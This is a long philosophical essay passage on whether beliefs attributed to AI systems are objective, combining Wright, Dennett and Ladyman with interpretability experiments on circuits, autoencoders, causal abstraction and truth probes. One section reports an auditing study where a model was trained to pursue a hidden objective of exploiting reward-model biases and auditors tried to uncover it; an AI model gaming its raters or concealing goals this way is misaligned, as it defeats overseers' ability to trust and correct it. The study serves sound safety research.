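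Boghossian makes a related argument about theories that say the meaning of a thought depends on how someone would use it in optimal conditions. Miller reports, in Weir and Miller's exchange about objective content, that Boghossian thinks these theories face an obstacle in principle, because what people come to believe about one thing depends on what else they believe. This is also true of interpreters, so a strange belief about training, probability or morality could mislead an interpreter who knew everything else. To exclude all such beliefs beforehand, we would have to know which verdicts were misleading.

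Interpretationists can avoid this charge by first choosing a standard for independent reasons, then asking whether fully informed interpreters who followed it would agree. Lewis's constraints, which he took from common sense, are one candidate. The test is fair because the interpreters could still disagree. With A and B they might well disagree, since both accounts make the detector perfectly rational and Lewis allows for differences in how training shapes a believer.

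### Cognitive command

Talk about a subject passes Wright's test of objectivity, which he calls cognitive command, if we can know a priori that any disagreement about it involves someone's cognitive shortcoming. The test doesn't require us to describe an ideal interpreter. Wright proposed an early version in *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, where the possible shortcomings are faulty data, incomplete data and a prejudiced assessment of the data. He made exceptions for vague statements and for cases in which one person reasonably demands a higher probability than another before accepting something.

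Wright (2021), in *Alethic pluralism, deflationism, and faultless disagreement*, imagines two diners who agree to leave a 12% tip but disagree about the amount, so at least one of them must have made an arithmetical mistake. If they disagree about whether sushi is delicious, it is much less obvious that either is at fault. Wright (1998), in *Comrades against Quietism*, lists talk about beliefs and desires among the subjects that realists and anti-realists have traditionally disputed.

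To show that talk about belief fails the test, we need a disagreement that no cognitive shortcoming explains. Suppose that A and B have all the data about the detector, have reasoned correctly, and still disagree because they weigh truth and rationality differently. Neither vagueness nor a difference in how much evidence they demand explains the difference between 0.43 and 0.75. A realist could reply that B has misjudged one piece of data, the detector's credence. Wright considers the same reply about humour, that someone who doesn't laugh has failed to notice that the joke is funny. He thinks that a realist who says this must explain how people detect such facts. Someone who identifies credences with states of the detector's activations could try to explain how people detect them. An interpretationist would find this much harder, because on that view there is no credence for B to have misjudged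 apart from the one the best interpretation assigns.

Simon Blackburn doubted that we could apply the test without first settling what kind of disagreement it is. In a remark Wright quotes, he says that a moral disagreement might instead show "a failure of imagination, or sympathy", or a difference of policy. If B is unmoved by the thought of someone losing their savings, B may be missing a fact or may only be unsympathetic, and we have to decide which before we can say whether B has a cognitive shortcoming.

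Others have worried that every subject passes the test. Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, responds to Williamson's charge that the test can be trivialized. Stewart Shapiro and William Taschek gave an argument for a similar conclusion, which Wright calls the Simple Deduction. A says the detector's credence is below one half, and B denies it. Suppose neither is mistaken. If A's claim were true, B would be mistaken, so A's claim is not true. But then A is mistaken, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to disagreements about sushi, so it seems that people can never disagree about a single claim without one of them being mistaken.

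Wright distinguishes fault in procedure, which is relying on bad evidence or reasoning badly, from the fault of holding a false opinion. Someone with poor eyesight can be right by luck that no traffic is coming, and a careful person can be unlucky and reach a false conclusion. The Simple Deduction shows that somebody's opinion is not true, but it doesn't show that anyone's procedure was at fault. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, defends Wright's earlier view that two people with all the relevant information and the same standards can disagree without epistemic fault, although only one of them is right.

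Interpretationists can't easily say that only one of two ideal interpreters is right. If A and B both interpreted the detector flawlessly from complete information and only A was right, a flawless interpretation could miss a fact about the detector's credence. Interpretationists could reply that B must have made a procedural mistake, but they would need a standard that identified it. Otherwise they must give up the idea that one of the two claims is simply true. If the credence is indeterminate, A and B are both mistaken, because each claims more than the facts support. If it is relative in Curry's sense, the Simple Deduction doesn't apply, because B isn't denying what A claims.

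### Agreeing about some beliefs

A moderate realist doesn't need ideal interpreters to agree about everything. They can treat a belief as indeterminate wherever competent, fully informed interpreters would differ about it. The facts about belief would then be objective but incomplete.

Suppose that competent interpreters of the fraud detector treat a missed fraud as anywhere from 1 to *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and each chooses the starting credence that fits the flags. They will all agree that the model considers a payment probably fraudulent if its likelihood ratio is above *k*, and probably legitimate if the ratio is below 1. They will disagree about the payments in between. If A and B are at the two extremes, *k* is 4. If we also admit C, who made a missed fraud 99 times as bad as a false alarm, *k* is 99, and the evidence of fraud must be overwhelming before all the interpreters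 agree that the model suspects it. But even C agrees with A and B about which of two payments the model considers more likely to be fraudulent.

Someone still has to decide whether C is competent. C says that the model expects one payment in a hundred to be fraudulent, but the true figure for the bank is one in five, and the figure in the model's training data was one in two. On C's account, the model is neither right about the bank nor reasonable given its training data, so A and B can both reject that account without agreeing on whether accuracy or reasonableness matters more. Moderate realism requires interpreters to agree only on which interpretations are bad enough to exclude, and they can often do that even when they disagree about which interpretation is best.

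If Dennett's comparison with code-breaking is right, the shortlist should usually be shorter for a language model than for a fraud detector. Competent interpreters might agree about most of the language model's ordinary factual beliefs and differ over cases where its statements don't match its actions. Moderate realism does not settle the case of the bank's customer, whose payment had a likelihood ratio of 3, as long as A and B both count as competent.

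## Experiments on competing interpretations of the same network

Full information about an AI system would include how it works inside, and researchers can read and alter every number in a trained network. If careful analyses of one network always found the same mechanism, A and B could at least agree about that mechanism. Experiments since 2025 have mostly found that such analyses do not always agree. The mechanism researchers report can depend on their method, their settings and even the random numbers they start from.

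Interpreters can disagree about a network's mechanisms and still attribute the same beliefs to it, just as two engineers can disagree about which wires in a calculator carry a digit and still agree about which sum it is calculating. Rival accounts of a network may predict different behaviour, describe different mechanisms or attribute different beliefs, but only different attributions of belief would directly support the relativism objection.

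### Several circuits for one task

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a neural network has learned and which parts of the network carry it out. They often look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that can do a task by itself. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the field's tests pick out a single explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

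Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking whether only the first is true or only the second. They listed every circuit that still gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and found 85. They then counted the ways to assign a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron in a circuit so that the gate's values matched the neuron's activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

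They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested these matches with interchange interventions, in which researchers run the network on one input, replace the activations of the chosen neurons with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would if the network were running the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of mapping them onto the network.

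Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number they found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, excluding networks with none. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations.

All these accounts agree on the network's answers, and the two algorithms also match the network's behavior under every intervention in the test, but the accounts describe different mechanisms. Such a tiny network probably doesn't believe anything, but if it believed that exactly one input was true, every account would be compatible with that. Someone who thinks beliefs are inner states might also treat each intermediate step as a belief. The first algorithm would then imply that the network believes at least one input is true, and the second that it believes only the first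 input is true. An interpretationist need not attribute either belief, since neither helps to predict what the network does.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers compare the ones that search algorithms find. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models in Pythia, a family of open language models. The circuits were for a copying task, in which a model was given a string of unrelated words, then the beginning of the string again, and had to produce the word that had come next. The search algorithm removed any connection that made little difference to the output. For each model, the researchers ran it three times on each of five selections of words, four of which differed in how common the words were in the training data.

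In the largest model, two circuits for copying equally common words shared on average 38.5% of the connections that either contained, and two circuits for copying words of different frequency shared 36.6%. Yet connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency improved copying at the other frequencies 97% as much as at their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues could also swap internal states between frequencies without disrupting the copying. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. Although the circuits for copying contain different connections, there is no good evidence that they compute different things, and they give an interpreter no reason to attribute different beliefs.

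Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that circuits for one task are generally interchangeable. Mahale used GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a task in which a sentence mentions two people, one of them gives something away, and the model must name the other. Mahale varied seven choices that an analyst makes when looking for a circuit, such as how to switch off a connection and how to score the result, using only options from published software. The search produced a circuit in 7,561 combinations, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short claim about the mechanism's size and which layers it was in. Pairs of these combinations gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim put the mechanism in the model's early layers, and the next most common put it in the late layers. The sets of sentences on which the circuits succeeded also overlapped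 hardly more than they would by chance.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right only about half the time, whereas the circuits found by Bayat Makou and colleagues recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy in every Pythia model but the smallest. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the claims being compared, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%. That is still a lot for one model and one task. But circuits that fail on different sentences make different predictions, so researchers can compare them with the whole model and reject the worse ones. This is more like correcting a careless interpreter than choosing between A and B. More than one circuit may survive the comparison, since *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little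 overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. But the model outputs the same name whether the early or the late layers are responsible for it.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied questions that are closer to ordinary factual belief. One required a model to get from *The Lion King* to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the activations they have when the model answers the simpler question of who the film's main character is. The model then preferred "Simba" to "Scar". This kind of change worked in 28 of 32 cases across three small models. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the model's preference. Two researchers could therefore find entirely different sets of neurons that were each enough to change the answer. They would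 disagree about where the answer came from but agree on what the model took it to be.

Yavuz also found 12 neurons in another model that affected its answers about capital cities, but found no evidence that they carried information about which city was the answer. Switching them off weakened the model's preference for the correct capital by 27%, while switching off random neurons did almost nothing. But when Yavuz gave them the activations they had for questions about other capitals, the model's preference barely changed. An interpreter who relied only on the first test could mistakenly conclude that the neurons represented the capital.

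### Features that depend on a random seed

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for features, combinations of neurons that represent something more specific. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns the dictionary as it is trained to reconstruct the original activations. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed.

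Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall, and did this once for each of two measures of similarity. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner on both measures and scored at least 0.7 on each, where 1 is a perfect match. For one layer of a small Pythia model, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% for a much larger model, Llama 3 8B. Even among nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others.

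Some of the unshared features were still interpretable. One dictionary had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up a model's activations and not a complete list of the features the model uses.

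How much the dictionaries differ depends on how researchers build and compare them. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older type of autoencoder. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used a different matching rule and matched only 1.1% to 3.9% of features across seeds, while *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a training method that makes the dictionaries more alike. The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for the model Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens shared only 2% of its features with that one, and a dictionary trained on 50 million shared 29%. Yet even the dictionary trained on the least data reconstructed the activations almost as well. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary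 contains the features another researcher would find.

Another reply, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), looks at the features that change with the seed. As Ghosh and colleagues summarize it, these features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and they cluster in small regions of the activation space that reappear across seeds. Similarly, two surveyors might map the same field, one using axes that point north and east, the other using axes that point north-east and north-west. Their coordinates would differ, but either surveyor could convert the other's. Where this comparison holds, the feature lists from two seeds differ only in how they describe the mechanism, and both are compatible with the same beliefs.

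The relativism objection doesn't hold if two interpreters disagree only because one's dictionary lacks a useful feature. Suppose interpreter A's dictionary has a feature for sarcasm and interpreter B's has none. When a chatbot writes that a collapsing bridge is "perfectly safe", B may think it is sincere and A may not. They would then attribute different beliefs to the chatbot, but only because B had missed some evidence. B could get that evidence by using A's dictionary or by asking the chatbot whether it would send a bus across the bridge.

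### Mapping any algorithm onto any network

Interchange interventions seem to provide a stricter test than reconstruction, because they check what a state does as well as what it is correlated with. Researchers use them to establish that a simpler algorithm correctly describes how changes inside the network affect its output, a relation called causal abstraction. The test requires an alignment map, which matches each step of the algorithm to aspects of the network's activations. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which in practice means rotating or reflecting the activation space and then selecting some of the new coordinates.

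Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped this restriction in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* and proved that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm for a task can be mapped onto any network that performs the task. Two of the assumptions explain why. Each layer must preserve enough information to recover the input, and for any desired output, each layer must have some activation that produces it. A complicated enough map can then read off the input, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose activations that make the network do the same, so researchers end up crediting the network with computation done by the map.

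Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not perform the task. They used the same kind of task as Mahale, with sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The algorithm works out the order of the names, then uses it to choose an answer. With a flexible non-linear map, this algorithm fitted untrained Pythia models perfectly. Taken at face value, the test would show that a network of random numbers was keeping track of who gave what to whom.

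The map failed when the test sentences used names that the researchers had not used to fit it. So the rival accounts make different predictions, and new cases can show that one is bad. Linear maps also gave more sensible results, since their success rose roughly with the model's ability. However, Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify taking this as evidence that the model represents information linearly, and some models represent some things non-linearly. In an experiment on a simpler task, linear maps appeared to show that a variable was easy to find in a network's early layers and hard to find in its third. That difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

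Smolin and Wilder restricted the link between a degree of belief and a model's answers for a similar reason. Later work on causal abstraction suggests further restrictions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends using separate parts of the system for separate variables, penalizing maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening in several places at once, but acknowledges that an artificial map can still pass if it is complicated enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions need not show where in the network each variable is. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that there is generally more than one alignment between an algorithm and a network.

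An interpreter who allows only linear maps and one who also allows nonlinear maps may therefore reach different conclusions from the same activations, and more activations won't necessarily settle which standard is better. But they disagree about belief only if they also think that a system believes whatever can be extracted from its activations with an acceptable map. An interpretationist has a good reason to reject this assumption. An untrained network doesn't behave as if it knew who had the mango, so an interpreter who credits it with this knowledge will predict its behaviour badly.

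### An audit with an answer key

Rival interpretations would be easier to judge if someone knew the right answer beforehand. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic tried to arrange this in an exercise that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue the hidden objective of getting high scores from the kind of program that developers use to rate responses during training, even where the program's ratings were wrong.

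The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about biases that such rating programs supposedly have, like a preference for recipes with chocolate in them. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model went on to exploit others that had appeared only in the documents. This is good evidence that it had acquired a general objective, because separately trained habits would not have included the new ones.

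Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams used different methods but attributed the same goal to the model. The fourth team had less evidence, and nothing suggests that it would have rejected their answer if it had seen what they saw. So this disagreement reflects ignorance rather than relativity. There were only four teams, and weights and data were always provided together, so we can't tell how much each kind of access contributed. The data also included documents describing the biases that the model was exploiting, a clue that auditors will rarely find.

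A trained-in objective is nonetheless a better answer key than most studies have. The developers chose it before any team began its interpretation, so the teams' agreement with one another was not the only evidence that they were right. In the circuit experiments, researchers could compare an account only with the network's behaviour and with other accounts. But the key records only what the developers tried to instil. To show that they had succeeded, they still had to observe the model in cases they had not trained it on and interpret the result. The exercise also concerns a goal, and the fraud detector shows how a different goal can compensate for a different belief. If the key recorded only that the developers wanted the detector to flag payments with a ratio above 1, it would fit both A's account and B's.

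### Probes for truth

Truth probes bear more directly on belief than circuits or features do. Researchers give a language model many true and false statements, record its activations, and train a probe to classify the statements as true or false from the activations alone. If the probe also works on new statements, the model may internally represent statements as true or false.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2025) sets out four conditions for treating such a marker as belief-like. It should be accurate on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects. The model should also use it in deciding what to output. A marker can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

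In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) describe an early probe that failed on negation. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on affirmative statements in 2023, and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the classifiers did not generalize to negated ones. Bürger and colleagues later found two relevant directions in models' activations. One separates true statements from false ones in general, while the other depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated.

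Invented numbers show how this could mislead a probe. Suppose a true statement scores +1 in the general direction and a false one scores −1. In the other direction, a true affirmative statement scores +2 and a false one −2, but negation reverses these signs. A probe that has seen only affirmative statements could work perfectly by adding the two scores:

| Statement | General direction | Other direction | Sum |
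|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| True, negated | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| False, negated | −1 | +2 | +1 |

If the probe counts any positive sum as "true", it gets every negated statement wrong. A probe that uses only the general direction gets all four kinds of statement right. The two probes classify affirmative statements the same way and negated statements in opposite ways, so researchers can find out which probe is mistaken.

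Later results are more encouraging. Marks and Tegmark found that in sufficiently large models, probes for truth trained on one set of statements also work on others, and that altering the activations can make a model treat a false statement as true. Friedman and Duede think this suggests a representation that meets the conditions of accuracy and uniformity. They add that Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence about use unclear, and that there is still no consensus on whether these models have beliefs.

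A probe learns whatever distinction its labels mark. In most lists of facts, the true statements are also the ones that experts widely believe, so a probe for "true" and a probe for "widely believed by experts" could give the same output for nearly every statement. The two interpretations still attribute different states to the model. Under the first, the model takes a statement to be true, while under the second it registers only that experts believe it. Researchers could try to separate the two by testing statements that experts have been wrong about, if the model has some other way of knowing the truth.

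Sometimes a change of labels makes less difference to which beliefs interpreters can attribute. In the Othello research, the results depend heavily on whether researchers label pieces as "black" or "white", or as "mine" or "the opponent's" from the current player's perspective. These labels suggest different mechanisms. But anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate "mine" into "black" or "white", so the two accounts can attribute the same beliefs about the board.

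### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede's main objection is that even a perfect probe for what a model treats as true might not detect belief. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman between believing something and accepting it. For the purposes of a trial, a lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Both states can guide what the lawyer says, and both must be fairly consistent. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance can change with what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to distinguish the two, and that researchers need to watch how a system behaves as the evidence and the stakes vary.

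Suppose a chatbot that plans routes for lorries sends one across a bridge, and a probe indicates that it treats "the bridge is safe" as true. When the cargo is explosive, it chooses another route. Perhaps it had only accepted that the bridge was safe, without believing it. But a system with a steady credence of 0.95 would make the same choices if an explosion were bad enough. Behaviour alone can't show how much of the choice is due to what the system believes and how much to how bad it considers an accident, which is what A and B disagree about.

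The probe could help here if the researchers used it again with the new cargo. If its output stayed the same while the route changed, that would favour a steady belief and a higher cost. If its output fell although the evidence about the bridge had not changed, acceptance would be more plausible. The researchers would still need behavioural evidence to establish what the probe measured, so Friedman and Duede are right that internal evidence can't identify a belief by itself. They recommend combining the two kinds of evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein had stressed the weakness of behavioural evidence, because a language model's behaviour is limited and offers of money give it no incentive. Models that act as agents now give interpreters much more behaviour to study, but the fourth audit team's failure shows that inspecting a system's internals can still help.

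A and B might still disagree about the fraud detector's credences even if they agreed completely about its mechanism. The detector could calculate the logarithm of the likelihood ratio and flag a payment whenever the result is above 0. A's and B's accounts both predict that threshold. The network needs only the threshold, so it may contain nothing that corresponds to the prior odds or to the costs separately. Every researcher could then find the same circuit, features and algorithm, and A would still attribute a credence of 0.43 where B attributed 0.75.

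## The objectivity of patterns in behaviour

Dennett would not be troubled that the fraud detector's network contains nothing that corresponds to prior odds or costs. He thinks a believer can conform to the principles of rational thought without representing them, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without anything in the bird representing them. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he treats beliefs as part of a pattern in what a system does. Interpretationists can therefore reply to the relativism objection that A and B may notice different patterns because they know different things, but neither can make a pattern appear or disappear.

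### When a pattern is real

Dennett starts with a pattern of dots that he calls bar code. A program prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row, which produces five black squares. Random noise then reverses the colour of some dots. Dennett shows six frames of the pattern, with noise ranging from 1% to 50%.

Suppose you want to send someone an exact copy of a frame. You can always list the dots one by one, which takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. You can also send the rule and a list of exceptions. With an efficient code, the exceptions take about 73 bits when the noise is 1%, 730 when it is 25% and 823 when it is 33%. At 50% they take all 900, so stating the rule only makes the message longer.

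For Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a full listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He adapts this from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a random series as one that no description much shorter than the series can reproduce. By this test, the pattern Dennett calls bar code is real in five of the frames but not in the sixth, even though the same program printed all six. The programmer's intentions don't settle whether the pattern is real. Likewise, if developers try to train a belief into a language model, but attributing the belief helps nobody describe what the model does, Dennett's test gives no reason to say that the model has it.

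Observers differ in which patterns they notice. If we rewrote a noisy frame as a string of base-16 digits, most people would see no order in it. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance but remember randomly placed pieces much less well, whereas beginners find both equally hard. Similarly, an interpreter who knows how developers trained a model may see order in answers that look haphazard to someone else, who on Dennett's account has missed a pattern that is really there.

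Dennett also needs to exclude patterns that people only imagine. He imagines Richard Rorty suggesting that talk of beliefs seems to predict well only because its users encourage one another. Dennett replies that astrologers also encourage one another, and that although people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, nobody has ever got rich by betting on them.

Dennett gets from dots to beliefs using the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of squares that are either on or off. At each step, a square is on if exactly three of its eight neighbours were on, keeps its state if exactly two were, and is otherwise off. Some small patterns of squares, known as gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. In principle, one could combine gliders and other patterns into a computer that plays chess against itself, filling about ten trillion squares.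 To predict the next move, an observer who knew only the rule for squares would have to work out the state of every square through a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who realized that the machine was playing chess could work out White's best move and predict that. The prediction would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but it would save an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks we save as much work when we predict what people will do by treating them as believers.

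### Two patterns in the same answers

More than one description may be worth having if we accept some mistakes in return for an easier description. Jones and Brown, the interpreters who later disagree about Ella, begin by betting on dots. Jones uses a simple pattern that is often wrong, and allows for this when choosing odds. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer mistakes but works harder on each prediction. When Brown calls the simpler pattern a mere appearance, Jones answers, "If it were an illusion, I'd be broke." Suppose each bet is a dollar at even odds, and Jones wins 90% of the time while Brown wins 95%. Jones then gains 80 cents a bet on average and Brown gains 90. If Jones can place nine bets in the time Brown needs for eight, they earn the same.

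Interpretations of a language model can differ in the same way. Suppose that a model answers a series of yes-or-no questions. A simple interpretation takes 50 bits to state and wrongly predicts 10% of the answers. A detailed one takes 200 bits and is wrong about 5%. To reproduce all the answers exactly, we need

total bits = length of the interpretation + *n* × *H*(*e*),

where *n* is the number of answers, *e* is the error rate, and

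*H*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*).

*H*(*e*) is the average number of bits per answer that an efficient code uses to record where the interpretation goes wrong. It is about 0.469 for the simple interpretation and 0.286 for the detailed one.

| Description | Bits for 600 answers | Bits for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bare list | 600 | 1,000 |
| Simple interpretation | 331 | 519 |
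| Detailed interpretation | 372 | 486 |

Both interpretations do better than the bare list in both columns, so both describe real patterns. But the simple one is better for 600 answers, the detailed one is better for 1,000, and the two are equally good at about 821.

The choice between interpretations also depends on how much errors cost. Suppose learning an interpretation costs a user one cent per bit, and each wrong prediction costs *c* cents. Over 1,000 answers, the simple interpretation costs 50 + 100*c* cents and the detailed one costs 200 + 50*c*. The simple one is cheaper only if a mistake costs less than three cents. Someone who asks the model about films and someone who asks it about medicines could therefore reasonably prefer different interpretations.

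A realist can accept all this. For a given number of answers, it is a mathematical fact how much each interpretation shortens the record and which shortens it more. But according to interpretationism, a system believes what the *best* interpretation attributes to it, and two patterns can both exist without either being best for every purpose. If the simple and detailed interpretations attribute different beliefs to the model, we still have to decide how many answers to count and how much a mistake matters before we can say which interpretation is best.

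The realist could insist on counting every answer the model would ever give. With enough answers, accuracy always outweighs length, so the interpreter's convenience would no longer matter. But by this standard, the model's weights would eventually beat even the detailed interpretation. A billion weights of 16 bits each describe the model's answers in 16 billion bits, with no mistakes if the answers are repeatable. After about 56 billion answers, this description would be shorter than the detailed interpretation and its list of errors combined. The best account of the model would then be its weights, and we would have no reason to mention beliefs. Dennett says something similar about Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs. A description of every neuron would predict more, but hardly anyone could use it. We need to tolerate some noise to find beliefs at all, and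 Dennett doesn't specify an amount that is right for everyone.

### When neither interpretation is better

Jones and Brown could at least agree about which pattern was better for a given purpose. Dennett concedes more in the case of Ella, where neither interpretation is better over the long run and no deeper fact settles the crucial cases on which they differ. Brown and Jones would not even agree about which of Ella's actions belonged to the pattern and which were noise. Davidson denied that two interpretations could tie in this way, and Dennett thinks he overlooked conflicting patterns "superimposed on the same data".

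Dennett's view still rules out some interpretations. Suppose an interpreter insists that Ella didn't believe a gun was loaded, because she thought the bullets were foil-wrapped chocolates. The interpreter must then explain why she thought that, probably by attributing another strange belief to her. An interpretation that needs more and more such beliefs soon becomes much worse than its rivals.

Compression also limits how much two tied interpretations can disagree. Suppose that two 50-bit interpretations each get 100 of a model's 1,000 answers wrong, so that stating either one and correcting its mistakes takes 519 bits. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree on 200 answers, and each is right on half of them. Using both takes 100 bits to state them and one more bit for each disputed answer, to record which was right. That is only 300 bits, far fewer than using either one alone.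 If they share 90 of their mistakes, however, they disagree on only 20 answers, and using both takes about 554 bits. This is more than using either one alone, so they remain tied.

A combined description relies on the interpretations where they agree and treats the disputed answers like coin tosses. This is close to saying that the disputed beliefs are indeterminate, which anyone could say, whichever interpretation they started with. Widespread disagreement between equally good predictors therefore doesn't have to make belief relative. A few disputed cases are harder to deal with, and they may be very important, like whether Ella will kill herself.

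### Are ties negligible for AI systems?

Dennett regarded ties between interpretations as important for metaphysics but almost irrelevant in practice, and Curry takes him to think they rarely, if ever, occur. But Dennett was talking about human beings, whose many connections with the world leave few interpretations that fit.

*Real Patterns* suggests another reason human interpreters rarely disagree. People don't usually choose how much noise to tolerate, because natural selection has built a balance between effort and accuracy into our senses, and culture has built one into the ways we describe one another. Other species strike the balance differently. In an example Dennett borrows from William Wimsatt, a bird hunts insects one at a time, while an anteater treats an area full of ants as a single source of food. Human beings have inherited similar habits of interpretation, so two neighbours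 who interpret a third will probably excuse the same lapses.

Nobody has inherited such habits for interpreting AI. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 where Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and where Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go to see the town where he was married. The answers all fitted the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, and Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing that belief to the model. In another trial, though, the model said Balzac was married in Paris. Frankish treats such answers as limits on an interpretation that works well overall. An auditor who had to guarantee the model's answers might reasonably conclude that it had no settled belief about the wedding. Frankish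 and the auditor could agree about every answer the model gave and disagree only about how many wrong ones to treat as noise.

In one way, a language model is easier to interpret than a person, because researchers can ask it thousands of questions. If two interpretations differ in accuracy, researchers can soon find out which is more accurate, unless the developers replace the model first. Ties between interpretations should therefore be rare for the ordinary factual beliefs of a capable language model, much as Dennett thought they were for people.

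Dennett's optimism is much less plausible for the fraud detector. He describes two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but interpret it as carrying out different programs, so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. He replies to the question of which program it is really carrying out, "This question has no answer." A and B also agree about everything the detector will do. Even for language models, his optimism applies only to ties. The simple and detailed interpretations of the 1,000 answers are not tied, since each is better for some users. Such disagreements may be common wherever people use AI for different purposes.

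### Attempts to reduce the number of real patterns

James Ladyman and Don Ross tried to make Dennett's test stricter. Under their 2007 definition, quoted in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (McAllister 2026), a real pattern must support predictions beyond the data in which it was found, and its description must be more economical than a full list of those data. A pattern is redundant, and so doesn't count, if a physically possible device could make the same predictions with less computation from another real pattern. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman sums this up by saying that real patterns play an indispensable part in generalizations that predict and explain.

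Neither A nor B meets this condition when only the flags are to be predicted. Anyone who knows that the detector flags a payment whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1 can predict every flag without mentioning credences or costs. A's credence of 0.43 and B's of 0.75 are therefore equally dispensable, and the threshold is the only pattern that meets the condition. A credence would become indispensable if it also helped to predict something else, such as the detector's forecasts of how many frauds to expect.

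Ladyman similarly complains that we can identify a glider in the Game of Life only by looking at the squares, whereas scientists usually want several kinds of evidence before they accept that something exists. Henri Poincaré, for instance, was persuaded that atoms were real when completely different methods gave matching counts of them. An interpreter of an AI system can look for similar agreement among the system's choices, forecasts and activations. If A's starting credence of 0.2 explained all three and B's 0.5 explained only the flags, A would have the better account. This is a sensible way to choose between interpretations in many cases, but the different kinds of evidence may not favour one over the others.

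Ladyman also points out that patterns hold at particular scales. Physicists can treat light as rays when its wavelength is small compared with the objects it meets, but otherwise they need wave theory, which also explains why the ray theory fails. The simple and detailed interpretations of the 1,000 answers might be related in the same way, if the detailed one predicted where the simple one would go wrong. Someone who used the simple one for convenience could then correct it using the detailed one. Brown and Jones can't reconcile their interpretations of Ella this way, because neither can predict when the other will be wrong.

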